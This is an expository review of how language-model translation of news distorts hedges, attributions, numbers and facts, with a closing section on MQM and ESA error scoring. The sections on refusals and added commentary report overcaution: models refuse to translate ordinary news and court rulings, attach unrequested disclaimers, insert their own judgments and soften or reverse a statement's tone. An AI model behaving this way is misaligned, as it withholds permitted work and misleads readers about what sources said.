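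This makes it harder to test whether a model is unable to keep a hedge or simply doesn't keep it. All of these models can write "may" in English, yet an explicit instruction recovered only about 22 of the 64 points lost on the news task. If the same instruction fails in Wolof, the model might still know how to express "may" in Wolof. One remedy is to translate the same items into a well-resourced language such as French. The loss that remains in French despite the instruction is a baseline that has little to do with scarce data, and only loss beyond that baseline suggests a weakness in the model's Wolof.

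Stricter prompts have also helped in translation, though on a different measure. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. On 30 news articles, a prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail preserved more facts than one that simply asked for a translation.

The two papers seem to conflict over decoding, the way a system picks each token from the model's probabilities. A system can sample tokens at random in proportion to their probability or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding raised distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more certain. Mohamed and colleagues found that removing nearly all randomness helped preserve factual accuracy, which slipped in the first two round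 trips and then held steady. At the highest randomness setting, accuracy kept falling.

Both results make sense if the errors have different origins. Random drawing occasionally picks an unlikely word, which can turn a lorry into a bus. Dropping a hedge, however, can be the likely choice. Suppose a model gives "caused" a probability of 60% and "may have caused" 40%. Random drawing keeps the hedge 40% of the time, while greedy decoding always drops it. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would always keep it. Greedy decoding exaggerates a model's existing tendency, and most of these models tend toward certainty. Neither paper tests this explanation. A setting that a newsroom chooses to prevent invented facts may make lost hedges more frequent.

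### Translating there and back

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, listed in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the closest large experiment to news translation. It put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation out of English and back, in 17 configurations that varied the intermediate language, the model and the arrangement of the chain. Hedges became rarer, while evidential markers and factive markers (words that treat a claim as true, such as "confirmed" or "realised") became more common. The texts also grew more formal, with fewer active verbs and more abstract nouns.

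Twelve rounds involve 24 translations, but a newspaper reader normally sees the result of one, so the finding matters for that reader only if much of the change happens early. This sometimes happens when models rewrite English. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, the scientific findings changed mostly in the first step and then levelled off, but the radiology sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Those sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific findings, so there were more markers left to remove. A heavily hedged news report could well keep changing in the same way.

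A round trip has a deeper weakness, which is that it cannot show which of its two translations caused a change. The total is the sum of what happened on the way out and on the way back:

δ(round trip) = δ(out) + δ(back)

An experimenter who compares the first English text with the last measures only the left-hand side. Take the health minister's statement that the outbreak may have started at the river port, and send it through Swahili:

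- The Swahili says that the outbreak started at the port, and the returning English says the same. The outward translation lost the hedge.
- The Swahili says "perhaps", and the returning English says that the outbreak started at the port. The Swahili reader got a faithful version, and the return trip lost the hedge.
- The Swahili says that the outbreak started at the port, and the returning English says that it may have. The two errors cancel, and the check finds nothing wrong.

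The last case is more plausible than it looks, because GPT-5.4 weakened so many claims in English. Adding rounds doesn't show which direction of translation caused a change, since every round includes both. Someone who knows Swahili has to read the intermediate text. A round trip is also a poor test of the translation out of Swahili that newsrooms need, because the model is working from Swahili that a machine translated from English, which may be plainer than what a journalist in Dodoma would write.

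Publishers who use back-translation as a check face the same problems. Kopanov, in *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation*, reports that news and creative texts appear to suffer most from round trips, and that heavy word overlap between the original and the back-translation can mask the loss. Kopanov advises against the method wherever meaning matters.

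### Does scarcity make it worse?

The choice of intermediate language affects how well facts survive translation. Mohamed and colleagues tested 150 news articles and six languages, and used a separate model to judge how much of each new English version the original supported. Facts disappeared more than four times as fast through Thai as through French with Llama 3.1 8B, and more than five times as fast with Mistral 7B. In one Thai chain, a report about a lorry driver fined for shedding a load of slabs became, after 100 rounds, a story about a small car that received $50,000 after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to how little Thai was in the models' training data and to the language's distance from English. Both models were small and are now old, and the experiment did not measure hedges.

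*CONFI-Lingual*, by Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues, comes closest to providing evidence on how hedges survive translation in low-resource languages. GPT-4o translated short English sentences containing confidence phrases, such as "I'm pretty certain it's", into 17 languages and back once, for a total of 3,570 round trips. The languages included Marathi, Kannada, Quechua, Belarusian, Nepali and Scottish Gaelic, all of which the paper classes as low-resource. A program then scored each phrase by how likely people are to rely on an answer that contains it.

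Confidence stayed about the same in 74.6% of the round trips, rose in 15.2% and fell in 10.2%. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases in ten of the 17 languages, including four of the six low-resource ones. The exceptions included Mandarin and Japanese as well as Quechua and Nepali, so scarcity of resources did not predict the result. Six of the seven languages without a significant rise are as distant from English in ancestry as the paper's scale allows, which casts doubt on Chechelnitsky and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is likelier in languages unlike English. In the six languages they checked, the change in confidence was also unrelated to an automatic estimate of translation quality, so a good score gave no assurance that hedges were preserved.

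These numbers warrant caution. The scoring program's average error on unfamiliar phrases was 0.314, and the cut-off for counting a change was 0.0321. If both figures are on the same scale, many of the individual changes could be noise, though noise alone would not obviously produce more increases than decreases. The sentences also expressed only a level of confidence and did not attribute claims to a source such as a minister or hospital.

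Whether translation loses more hedges with low-resource languages is an open question. It could lose more because a model that has learned little about how two languages correspond relies more on what usually appears in the target language, and English news usually sounds confident. But a weak model may instead translate almost word for word and keep "may" because it cannot produce a smoother sentence.

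Bernárdez Sanchís examined New Testament passages in Quechua that lack hearsay markers. A model that had learned Quechua mainly from scripture like this might present a government minister's guess as direct knowledge when translating news into the language. Nobody appears to have tested this.

A proper test could be small. Several models would each produce one translation of the same authentic news reports written in the language, and bilingual evaluators would compare the certainty and source of every claim with the original.

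### More source words, fewer sources

Studies appear to disagree about what happens to attribution. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* found that words pointing to evidence became more frequent, while *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found that attributions and quotations disappear.

Despite its title, the second paper tested how AI agents relay a story, not how they translate one. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a city council's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, sums, quotations and hedges. They gave the story to a copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which received the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. Over 100 runs of the chain, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details reached the end. The name of the city always survived. Hedges had a half-life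 of one step, meaning half were gone after a single relay, and quotations lasted one to three steps. The story contained only two hedges and two quotations, so the exact half-lives are not very reliable, but the order of loss is clear enough.

Another experiment used a text that introduced three viewpoints on data privacy with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three viewpoints remained on average, and the text increasingly presented the matter as a framework with components instead of a disagreement between people. Human participants rated relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

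Part of the disagreement comes from the task. The relayed story shrank to about 50 words because the instruction asked for the important parts, and it lost attributions along with most other details. A translator normally has to keep everything, so the rate at which quotations disappeared in the relay does not indicate how often translation would drop them.

The rest of the difference arises because one study counted how often words of a certain type occur, while the other tracked whether particular details survived. The same sentence can gain such words while losing details. When the models in Belem and colleagues' experiment turned a hedged finding into "Researchers have discovered", they added a source word and removed the doubt without identifying the researchers. Similarly, the unfaithful Swahili version of the outbreak story uses "Health authorities have confirmed", which contains at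 least as much source language as the original, but it no longer names Lena Moru. An auditor would miss this change by counting words such as "said" and "confirmed", but would find it by comparing the named source of each claim.

The intermediate language may also contribute. If a model translating into Turkish uses the indirect past-tense ending, the return translation may render it as "reportedly" where the English original had no such word. That could raise the count of evidential words even if no model has learned to write like a journalist. This remains a guess until someone compares intermediate languages that have such grammar with ones that don't.

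In the BBC articles, passive sentences that name the agent with "by" disappeared disproportionately. If "The clinic was shelled by government forces" (an invented example) loses its last three words, it is still grammatical, true and about the same event, but the reader no longer learns who fired. In war reporting, that can be the fact in dispute. Abstract nouns, which became more common, can also leave out the agent, as in "the shelling of the clinic". With a verb of communication, as in "the figures were released by the ministry", removing the agent also removes the source.

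The relay experiments also show that models don't always push certainty upward. Ghafouri and Ferrara took ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and relayed each one 100 times. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so tentative texts became firmer and confident ones became milder. This suggests that in news, a cautious epidemiologist may come out sounding surer than she was, and a minister who called something an absolute certainty may come out sounding measured. An analyst who monitors official statements would worry more about the second error.

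### What readers take from a hedge

A hedge that is kept in translation may still affect its new readers differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German and Japanese. They saw hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in both languages, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

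People relied more on answers with confidence markers of any strength in Japanese than in English, with rates of 79% and 66% for strong markers. For weak markers, the researchers explain the difference by saying that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. In French and German, people relied on answers with weak and moderate markers about as much as they did in English.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge from phrases how likely an AI system seemed to think its own answer was correct, giving a lower and an upper bound for each. Averaged over 80 phrases per language, the bounds were 39% and 61% in English, 39% and 68% in Hindi, and 47% and 69% in Italian. Hindi and Italian speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than English speakers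 did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values than speakers of most other languages did. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Each language also had only seven to ten usable annotators.

The Japanese results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Readers in one study trusted confident answers more, while readers in the other thought them less confident. A person can think a speaker is somewhat unsure and still rely on the answer.

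Neither study covers news or a low-resource language, so an auditor can't use them to determine which Swahili or Quechua hedge matches "may". They do show that being a dictionary equivalent is not enough to make a hedge match. English readers' lower and upper bounds were about 23 points apart and Hindi readers' were 29, so a translator could not meet, and an auditor could not check, a requirement that a translated hedge convey exactly the same probability. It is more realistic to require a hedge that local readers place in the same broad band, and to have several of them confirm this for the few hedges that news reports use most.

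Bilingual evaluators also miss some errors. Tosun (2024), in *Machine translation*, showed 36 Turkish–English bilinguals 80 short sentences beside their translations, with no time limit, and asked whether each translation was accurate. Tosun had made half of the translations wrong by adding or removing the marking of how the speaker knew about the event, so the study does not measure any translation system's error rate. Each participant's score was the share of correct translations they accepted minus the share of incorrect ones they accepted, so 1 is perfect and 0 means they could not tell the two apart.

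| Translation | Learned English after age 12 | Learned English earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English, speaker saw the event | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Turkish to English, speaker did not see it | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| English to Turkish, speaker saw the event | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| English to Turkish, speaker did not see it | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The people with the strongest Turkish judged translations almost perfectly when the Turkish verb marked first-hand knowledge. When it marked hearsay or inference, they accepted English translations that dropped the marking more readily than ones that kept it. Simple inattention may not explain this. The versions Tosun treated as correct used phrases such as "apparently" and "it seemed like", which can sound more doubtful than the Turkish ending, so a bilingual reader might reasonably prefer the plain past tense. Either way, asking fluent evaluators whether a translation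 is accurate will not reliably reveal a missing evidential. Asking them directly how the speaker of each version knows what happened is more likely to reveal it.

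## Wrong words, omissions, additions and refusals

In September 2026, Facebook's automatic English translation of a post from BBC Cymru Fyw, the BBC's Welsh-language news service, described two farmers as having completed "an ethnic harvesting challenge". In *Trust tech translation?*, Holderness (2026) cites a social media user's correction that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours to raise money for charity, and asks for a Welsh speaker to double-check it. The post's web address supports the correction because it includes the original Welsh phrase *her gneifio eithriadol*, which means "an exceptional shearing challenge".

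Readers who know no Welsh could still tell that something was wrong, because there is no such thing as an ethnic harvesting challenge. They would be much less likely to notice another error in the same sentence, which has the farmers coming from "the Powys village" where the Welsh has *o ogledd Powys*, "from north Powys".

Readers can't detect some errors from the translation alone. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a timetable in Udmurt, a language of the Volga region of Russia, that runs from Mondays to Saturdays. A translation system rendered this as "Monday through Friday". The English is grammatical and the timetable is plausible, so only someone who reads Udmurt could find out that Saturday is missing.

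### The right kind of word, but the wrong one

Translation systems mix up words of the same kind, such as animals, weekdays, months, colours and numbers. Nielsen and colleagues at Google call this the "alligator problem", after systems that put crocodiles where other animals belonged. One system translated a sentence in Twi, a language of Ghana, as "I want to be a crocodile just one day", when the original said "dog".

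The mistake comes from how these systems learn. Most small languages have almost no translated text outside religious writing, so developers train on ordinary text in each language separately. From such text a model can learn to group an Udmurt word with the weekdays, because they appear in similar sentences, but it is much harder to learn which weekday the word means. A few translated examples might make that clear, but the model may never have seen any.

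To measure the problem, Nielsen and colleagues took dedicated systems that translate from 122 low-resource languages into English. They drew up a list of English words for animals, colours, weekdays, months and numbers, and found every place where a reference translation uses one. Let N be the number of such places, R the number where the system produced the right word, and W the number where it produced a different word from the same group. Then:

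correct = R / N

confusion = W / N

unknown = (N − R − W) / N

The unknown share mixes real failures with harmless synonyms, such as "a dozen" for "twelve", so confusion is the more useful figure. The measure covers only translation into English because it searches for exact words, and many languages change a word's form to fit the sentence. Udmurt *oshtolez'*, "April", becomes *oshtoleze* in "in April 2020", and an exact search would count that as a failure.

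Nielsen and colleagues gave each draft translation to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, and asked it to correct wrong words. The prompt included a lexicon of about 4,000 entries for the language. The table gives percentages of the listed words, first for all 122 languages and then for the one-fifth of those languages with the most confusion.

| Languages and method | Correct | Confusion | Unknown |
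|---|---|---|---|
| All, draft | 59.4 | 3.8 | 36.9 |
| All, edited with whole lexicon | 62.4 | 2.8 | 34.8 |
| Most confused fifth, draft | 49.6 | 8.3 | 42.2 |
| Most confused fifth, edited without lexicon | 51.1 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| Most confused fifth, edited with matching entries only | 53.0 | 6.0 | 40.9 |
| Most confused fifth, edited with whole lexicon | 57.0 | 4.8 | 38.2 |

The whole lexicon probably worked better than a selection because words change form. Of the words that the editing step corrected, only 56.1% appeared in the source in their dictionary form, so a program that looked up exact matches would have missed the rest. The gains also varied by language, with confusion falling from 12.5% to 4.3% in Khasi, spoken in north-east India, but rising from 13.5% to 15.9% in Manx.

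News reports are full of numbers and days, so even a confusion rate of 3.8% can affect many reports. If errors were independent, a report with ten such words would have about a 32% chance of containing at least one confused word, and a 58% chance in the worst fifth of languages. A general quality score barely changes when confusion falls. In that worst fifth, the lexicon cut confusion by more than 40%, while the score for overlap with the reference translations rose by one point out of 100.

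Large numbers also go wrong because languages group digits differently. Chinese has single words for ten thousand and a hundred million but none for a million or a billion, so translating a budget figure requires a small calculation. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested nine open models on figures from real business documents. On large units, the models averaged 78% correct from Chinese into English and 82% in the other direction. Llama 3.1 8B turned revenue of $100 billion into $10 billion, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B turned assets of $350 billion into $3.5 trillion. These are 2024 models, and newer ones probably calculate better, but the same risk exists with Nepali and other South Asian languages, which count in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million).

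A model sometimes replaces a number with a phrase commonly associated with it. One model in the test translated "ranked 4th place" into Chinese as "won bronze medal", which would lead readers to believe the athlete had won a medal.

The repair that worked best for large numbers extracted each number and its translation, converted both to digits with ordinary software rather than the model, and replaced the translated number if they differed. This is easier to build for a small language than most checks because it needs only the language's number words.

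### Invented content

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe invented text that their own quality checks and human translators found in the output of language models at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. In detached output, almost nothing came from the source. Partially detached output contained an invented passage inside a real translation. In minimally detached output, the subtlest kind, the model added only a word or two. For example, an Italian translation of a property description described a "breathtaking" view of the sea where the English mentioned only a view.

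Older systems tended to make more obvious errors, such as repeating one word dozens of times, which readers can notice without knowing the source language. An added adjective or name is harder to notice because the model generates words that are likely in context, so the addition fits its sentence.

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba, reports the most alarming published rates. It tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 languages. The models "hallucinated" in 33% to 58% of cases, except for one small model at 84%. The trade publication Slator covered the study in *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board".

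Those rates apply only to sentences on which a model had already failed. Wu and colleagues had four models translate about four million English texts, which produced 16 million translations. Three other models flagged possible hallucinations, and professional linguists confirmed 5,435 of them, or about one in 3,000 translations. The 17 models then translated only the source texts of those cases. In the full set of translations, the rate peaked at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer texts.

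The "hallucination" count covers text left untranslated, text in the wrong language, repetition and invented facts. None of these four categories covers omitted content, although Slator's article lists it. For GPT-4o-mini, 69% of the confirmed cases were in the wrong language, which the intended reader would notice at once. For Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max, 69% were invented facts. In one such case, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

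An auditor of low-resource news can't use either figure as an estimate. The selected sentences overstate the ordinary rate, and the rate of one in 3,000 is probably too low for Yoruba or Khasi because all 11 languages tested have plenty of text. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) supports this with earlier measurements of dedicated translation systems. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, their rates exceeded 10% for some pairs, including English–Pashto and both directions of English–Welsh. In low-resource pairs, repetition was less common and detached output more common, so the failures were harder to see.

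Current systems should do better, but how much better is unclear. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection in which professional translators marked invented passages in about 351,000 translations across 38 language pairs. This gives developers of automatic detectors far more data than they had before.

Additions are not always errors. Vasileva and Sim found that language models sometimes add words for the reasons a good human translator would. In translations of English news, "NSW" became "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and a hospital's "A&E" became the Italian for "emergency room". "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

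Their example of a harmful addition looks very similar. An English sentence said that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatened world peace, and the Dutch translation specified that the programme was North Korea's. This is a harmless clarification if the previous sentence was about North Korea, but if it was about Iran, the translation attributes the threat to the wrong country.

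Spelling something out adds a claim only when the source doesn't settle what it means. "NSW" in an article on Australian planning can only mean New South Wales, so writing the full name leaves the claim record unchanged. "Its" in an isolated sentence could refer to several countries, and choosing one adds a claim. "Al's" could be a shop, a bar or a garage, so adding "shop" is right only if the rest of the text shows that it is one. An evaluator who sees one sentence at a time therefore can't judge such additions.

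Software can't easily tell them apart either. Vasileva and Sim built a program that looks for stretches of translation with no counterpart in the source. On 197 English–Italian items, it caught 17 of 22 additions and raised 59 false alarms. The five additions it missed were each one word long. Most of the false alarms came from mismatched or freely translated phrases, and only three were helpful explanations.

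A helpful addition is also little evidence that the words around it are translated correctly. One of the Italian translations correctly expands "DOJ" to "Department of Justice". But in the same passage, "watchdogs" that had praised the department became *cani da guardia* (guard dogs), and "advocates" who had criticised it, meaning campaigners, became *avvocati* (lawyers). Italian readers may notice that "guard dogs" is a mistake, but they have no reason to question "lawyers", so they will be wrong about who is criticising the department.

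### Missing content

An omission is the hardest of these errors to see from the translation alone, because no word looks suspicious. Tang and colleagues' study of numbers contains an example that they don't remark on. Their Chinese test sentence said that a company's revenue exceeded $100 billion and its net profit reached $50 million. Google Translate left out "net profit" and wrote that revenue "exceeded $100 billion, reaching $50 million". Tang and colleagues were checking the figures, which were all correct, and singled this out as the only accurate translation among those they compared.

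Some omissions leave a contradiction that an alert reader might catch. But if a system drops "according to the district hospital" from a report of eleven deaths, the sentence still reads normally and gives no sign that anything is missing.

Probability suggests one way this could happen. Suppose that a system has reached the point where the phrase about the hospital belongs. It gives a probability of 80% to starting the phrase and 20% to skipping it. The phrase has several good wordings in the target language, so even the likeliest wording has a probability of only 20% once the phrase has begun. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way, the two best complete translations compare as follows:

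with the phrase: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

without the phrase: 0.2

A system that searches for the single most probable translation, as many dedicated translation systems do, will leave the phrase out, even though the translations that include it in some form are together four times as likely. A system that takes the most probable token at each step would keep it. The numbers are invented, and real omissions also have other causes, including a model's failure to interpret the phrase.

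The frequency of omissions is hard to establish because so few people have counted them. *HalOmi* (2023) is an exception. Its annotators marked both missing and invented content in output from Meta's NLLB-200, in languages that included Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. But NLLB-200 is now old, and the headline rates from Wu and colleagues do not measure omissions in newer models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *M2PO* that automatic scores often rate translations with partial omissions or inventions too highly, which makes them a poor substitute for counting.

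A publisher with no bilingual staff can catch some omissions by comparing the names, figures and quotation marks in the original and the translation. That comparison would miss a dropped attribution, such as "according to the district hospital", unless someone had listed the source of each claim beforehand.

### Refusals

A language model can also refuse to translate. Developers train models to turn down requests for harmful material, and many add a separate filter that blocks certain outputs. Neither safeguard reliably distinguishes writing a threat from translating a report about one. Vasileva and Sim found that some models refused to translate text because of swearing, threatening language or copyright. In one case, a user's complaint about a file that would not open contained profanity, so the model declined to translate it and offered to help with a politer version.

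The GDELT Project reports in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* that language models "routinely" refused to translate mainstream news articles on the grounds that the story went against the values of the company that built the model. GDELT argues that the result is a "surreal Western utopia" in which coverage that challenges a comfortable view of the world never reaches the analyst. The post reads as a practitioner's account, with no date, model names or counts. Its mention of "US President Biden" suggests that GDELT wrote it before January 2025, so the models it describes are probably several generations old.

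Controlled tests confirm that refusals happen, but less often than "routinely" implies. In *MultiSlav* (2025), GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of requests to translate general sentences, and Google's PaLM 2 returned nothing for 0.12%. The blocked sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives and killing, which are common in news. Blocking also depended on the target language. A sentence about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived was translated into Polish, but the filter blocked its translation into Czech.

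The best recent test comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which uses language models to draft translations of its rulings. In criminal cases, these models sometimes refuse or add warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) had five open models translate 100 extracts from public rulings between German, French, Italian and English, running each request three times.

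| Model | Developer | Refused | Added a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI, US | 7.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba, China | 0% | 0% |

These rates would overestimate the rates for ordinary news, because Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the most severe extracts they could find, and 89 of the 100 concerned sexual offences or children. But newspaper court reporters and human rights monitors do write about such cases.

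Llama refused 13.6% of requests for a French translation but only 1.9% for a German one. The two models that often refused did so more when the instruction was in the source language than when it was in the target language. About a quarter of the variation in refusals was due to chance, so repeating a request sometimes worked.

None of these languages is low-resource. *HealMed* (2026) provides some evidence on smaller languages, though it tested medical questions, not translation. GPT-4o declined 2% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.44% across all nine languages. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. Choosing a model built for translation may also help. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which used translations of abusive comments, a model tuned for translation refused less often than a general Llama 3 model in every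 language tested.

Whether a model refuses a political question can depend on the developer's country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. A model that will not answer a question about a politician may still translate an article about one, so these results can help auditors choose what to test but don't predict whether a model will refuse to translate.

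A monitoring service that translates 50,000 articles a day may not notice when a model refuses to translate some of them, though a person who asked for a single translation would. The refusal message, or an empty field, goes into the database, a search for their topic finds fewer articles, and an analyst may conclude that the local press has lost interest in it.

### Added commentary and softened tone

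Gemma 4 rarely refused in the Swiss test, but it attached a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, and to 41.2% of those into English. Counting only refusals would make it look nearly perfect. When asked to summarise one ruling, it began by calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse". The court had not written that, even if few people would disagree with it, and Wuhrmann and colleagues worry that such remarks could influence how court staff see a case. In a translated news story, readers would take such a remark for the reporter's own.

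GDELT describes commentary inserted into the middle of a politician's statement, which is harder to recognise and remove than a separate warning, such as a closing note with a helpline number. It also reports translations that completely changed the tone of the original, including Kremlin statements that came out praising the Ukrainian government and condemning Putin. GDELT blames safety filters and training on human ratings. This is plausible, since raters may well prefer an answer that disowns propaganda, but the post includes no test of this explanation.

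*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) summarises two newer studies that come closer to political news. Levit and colleagues (2025) found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though not with every model. Smirnov (2026) found that translations of a disputed civil-society document could make it look legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the source was in Russian or Ukrainian. Neither change would be as obvious as a refusal.

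Gorovaia and colleagues tested eight recent models from the United States, China and France. They asked each model for a recipe in the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without saying which language that was. They wrote the requests in 17 languages. A cautious translator would ask what the client meant. The models rarely refused outright, and in many of the 15,680 responses they simply picked a language, most often Russian. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more often than the others. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus explained its choice least often.

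The request is artificial, since no newsroom would leave out the target language. But news often contains phrases whose meaning depends on who is speaking, such as "the occupied territories" or "the legitimate government". A model that chooses one meaning without flagging the ambiguity, as these models chose Russian, may commit the publisher to one side of a dispute.

Establishing how often this happens in ordinary news would take bilingual readers, and no such count of current models seems to exist. Using another model as the judge is risky. For *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated descriptions of emergencies into 29 languages and asked both people and models how urgent each one was. In a small study, people gave consistent answers across languages. Llama 3.2, a small model, rated the same emergency anywhere from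 "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. An auditor relying on its ratings would have blamed the translations for changes in tone that human readers did not see.

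## Marking errors with professional typologies

An auditor who finds a wrong weekday, a missing attribution and a clumsy phrase in a translated article has to decide how much each error counts. Translation companies make the same decision when they check manuals and contracts, using error typologies, which are lists of error types with rules for judging how serious each error is and for turning the marked errors into a score. The best known is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

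### How MQM works

MQM came out of QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded research project of the early 2010s. Companies were using their own checklists, so nobody could compare the results. The project drew up a shared list of more than 80 error types, from which each user picks the few that matter for the job. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), a volunteer group called the MQM Council has developed the framework since 2016 and turned a widely used subset of the list into a standard short version, MQM Core. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an evaluation, explains that choosing from a common list lets evaluators, translators and clients understand each other's results.

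An MQM evaluation has five steps:

1. The organiser chooses the error types and sets the weights.
2. An evaluator compares the translation with the source and highlights each stretch that contains an error.
3. The evaluator gives each error a type.
4. The evaluator gives each error a severity, normally minor, major or critical.
5. The organiser adds up the penalties, often dividing by the length of the text.

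The seven main categories are accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions (grammar and spelling), style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design. LILT, a translation software company, adds an eighth for faults in the source text. LILT's accuracy subtypes include addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text, over-translation (wording more specific than the source), and under-translation (wording less specific than the source). W3C's *MQM Terminology* assigns every error a root cause as well as a type and a severity. An auditor can use the root cause to record whether a model dropped a hedge because it was unable to keep it or because it does so by default.

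A minor error normally costs 1 point and a major error 5:

penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors

Some evaluations also use a critical level. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, give critical errors 25 points and adjust for length:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words in the translation)

If the result is below zero, the score is zero.

ISO 5060, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, gives general guidance on using this kind of marking to evaluate human translation, raw machine translation and machine translation that a person has corrected. It covers how to combine error types and penalty points into an error score and a quality rating, and what competences evaluators need. A newsroom can cite it in a contract so that both sides know what kind of evaluation they have agreed to, but the newsroom still has to decide which errors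 matter most and what score is good enough.

### One paragraph, two translations

Take another invented news paragraph:

> The finance ministry may have approved the sale of the national grain reserve in March, two officials said. Traders in the capital said prices had already fallen by a fifth since the start of the month. The ministry did not answer questions on Friday. Farmers' groups plan to march to parliament next week, and the opposition has asked for a debate. The reserve now holds enough maize to feed the country for four months, according to the national statistics office.

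Suppose two systems translate it into a low-resource language, using 100 words each. The first translation keeps every claim but contains ten awkward phrases. The second reads fluently, but its opening sentence omits the hedge and the two officials, and says that the finance ministry approved the sale of the national grain reserve in March.

The ten awkward phrases are minor errors. How much the second translation loses depends on the evaluator:

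| Translation | Errors marked | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but clumsy | Ten minor | 10 | 90 |
| Fluent but distorted | One minor | 1 | 99 |
| Fluent but distorted | One major | 5 | 95 |
| Fluent but distorted | Two major (hedge and source) | 10 | 90 |
| Fluent but distorted | One critical | 25 | 75 |

The distorted translation scores higher if the evaluator marks one error, whether minor or major. If the evaluator marks the hedge and the source as separate errors, the two translations score the same. The faithful translation scores higher only if the evaluator marks the distortion as critical.

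A careful evaluator could still choose "minor", because the translation has the right ministry, sale, reserve and month, and common definitions of a minor error include anything that leaves the core message intact. Evaluators therefore need to be told whether "may have" is part of the core message.

Raising the weights would fix this paragraph but not the general problem. With the usual weights, a translation with *d* major errors scores higher than one with *n* minor errors whenever 5*d* is less than *n*, and a long article can contain many awkward phrases. A serious error also lowers the score less in a longer article. One critical error in an otherwise perfect 1,000-word article leaves a score of 97.5.

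### ESA and its contrastive version

Error Span Annotation (ESA) saves time and training by not requiring evaluators to choose a category for every error. The evaluator highlights errors, marks each as minor or major, and gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. WMT, an annual conference where research groups and companies compare their translation systems, adopted ESA in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESA sorted the competing systems into 37% more distinguishable groups than the previous method, with half as many human judgments. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). WMT used MQM for the other two.

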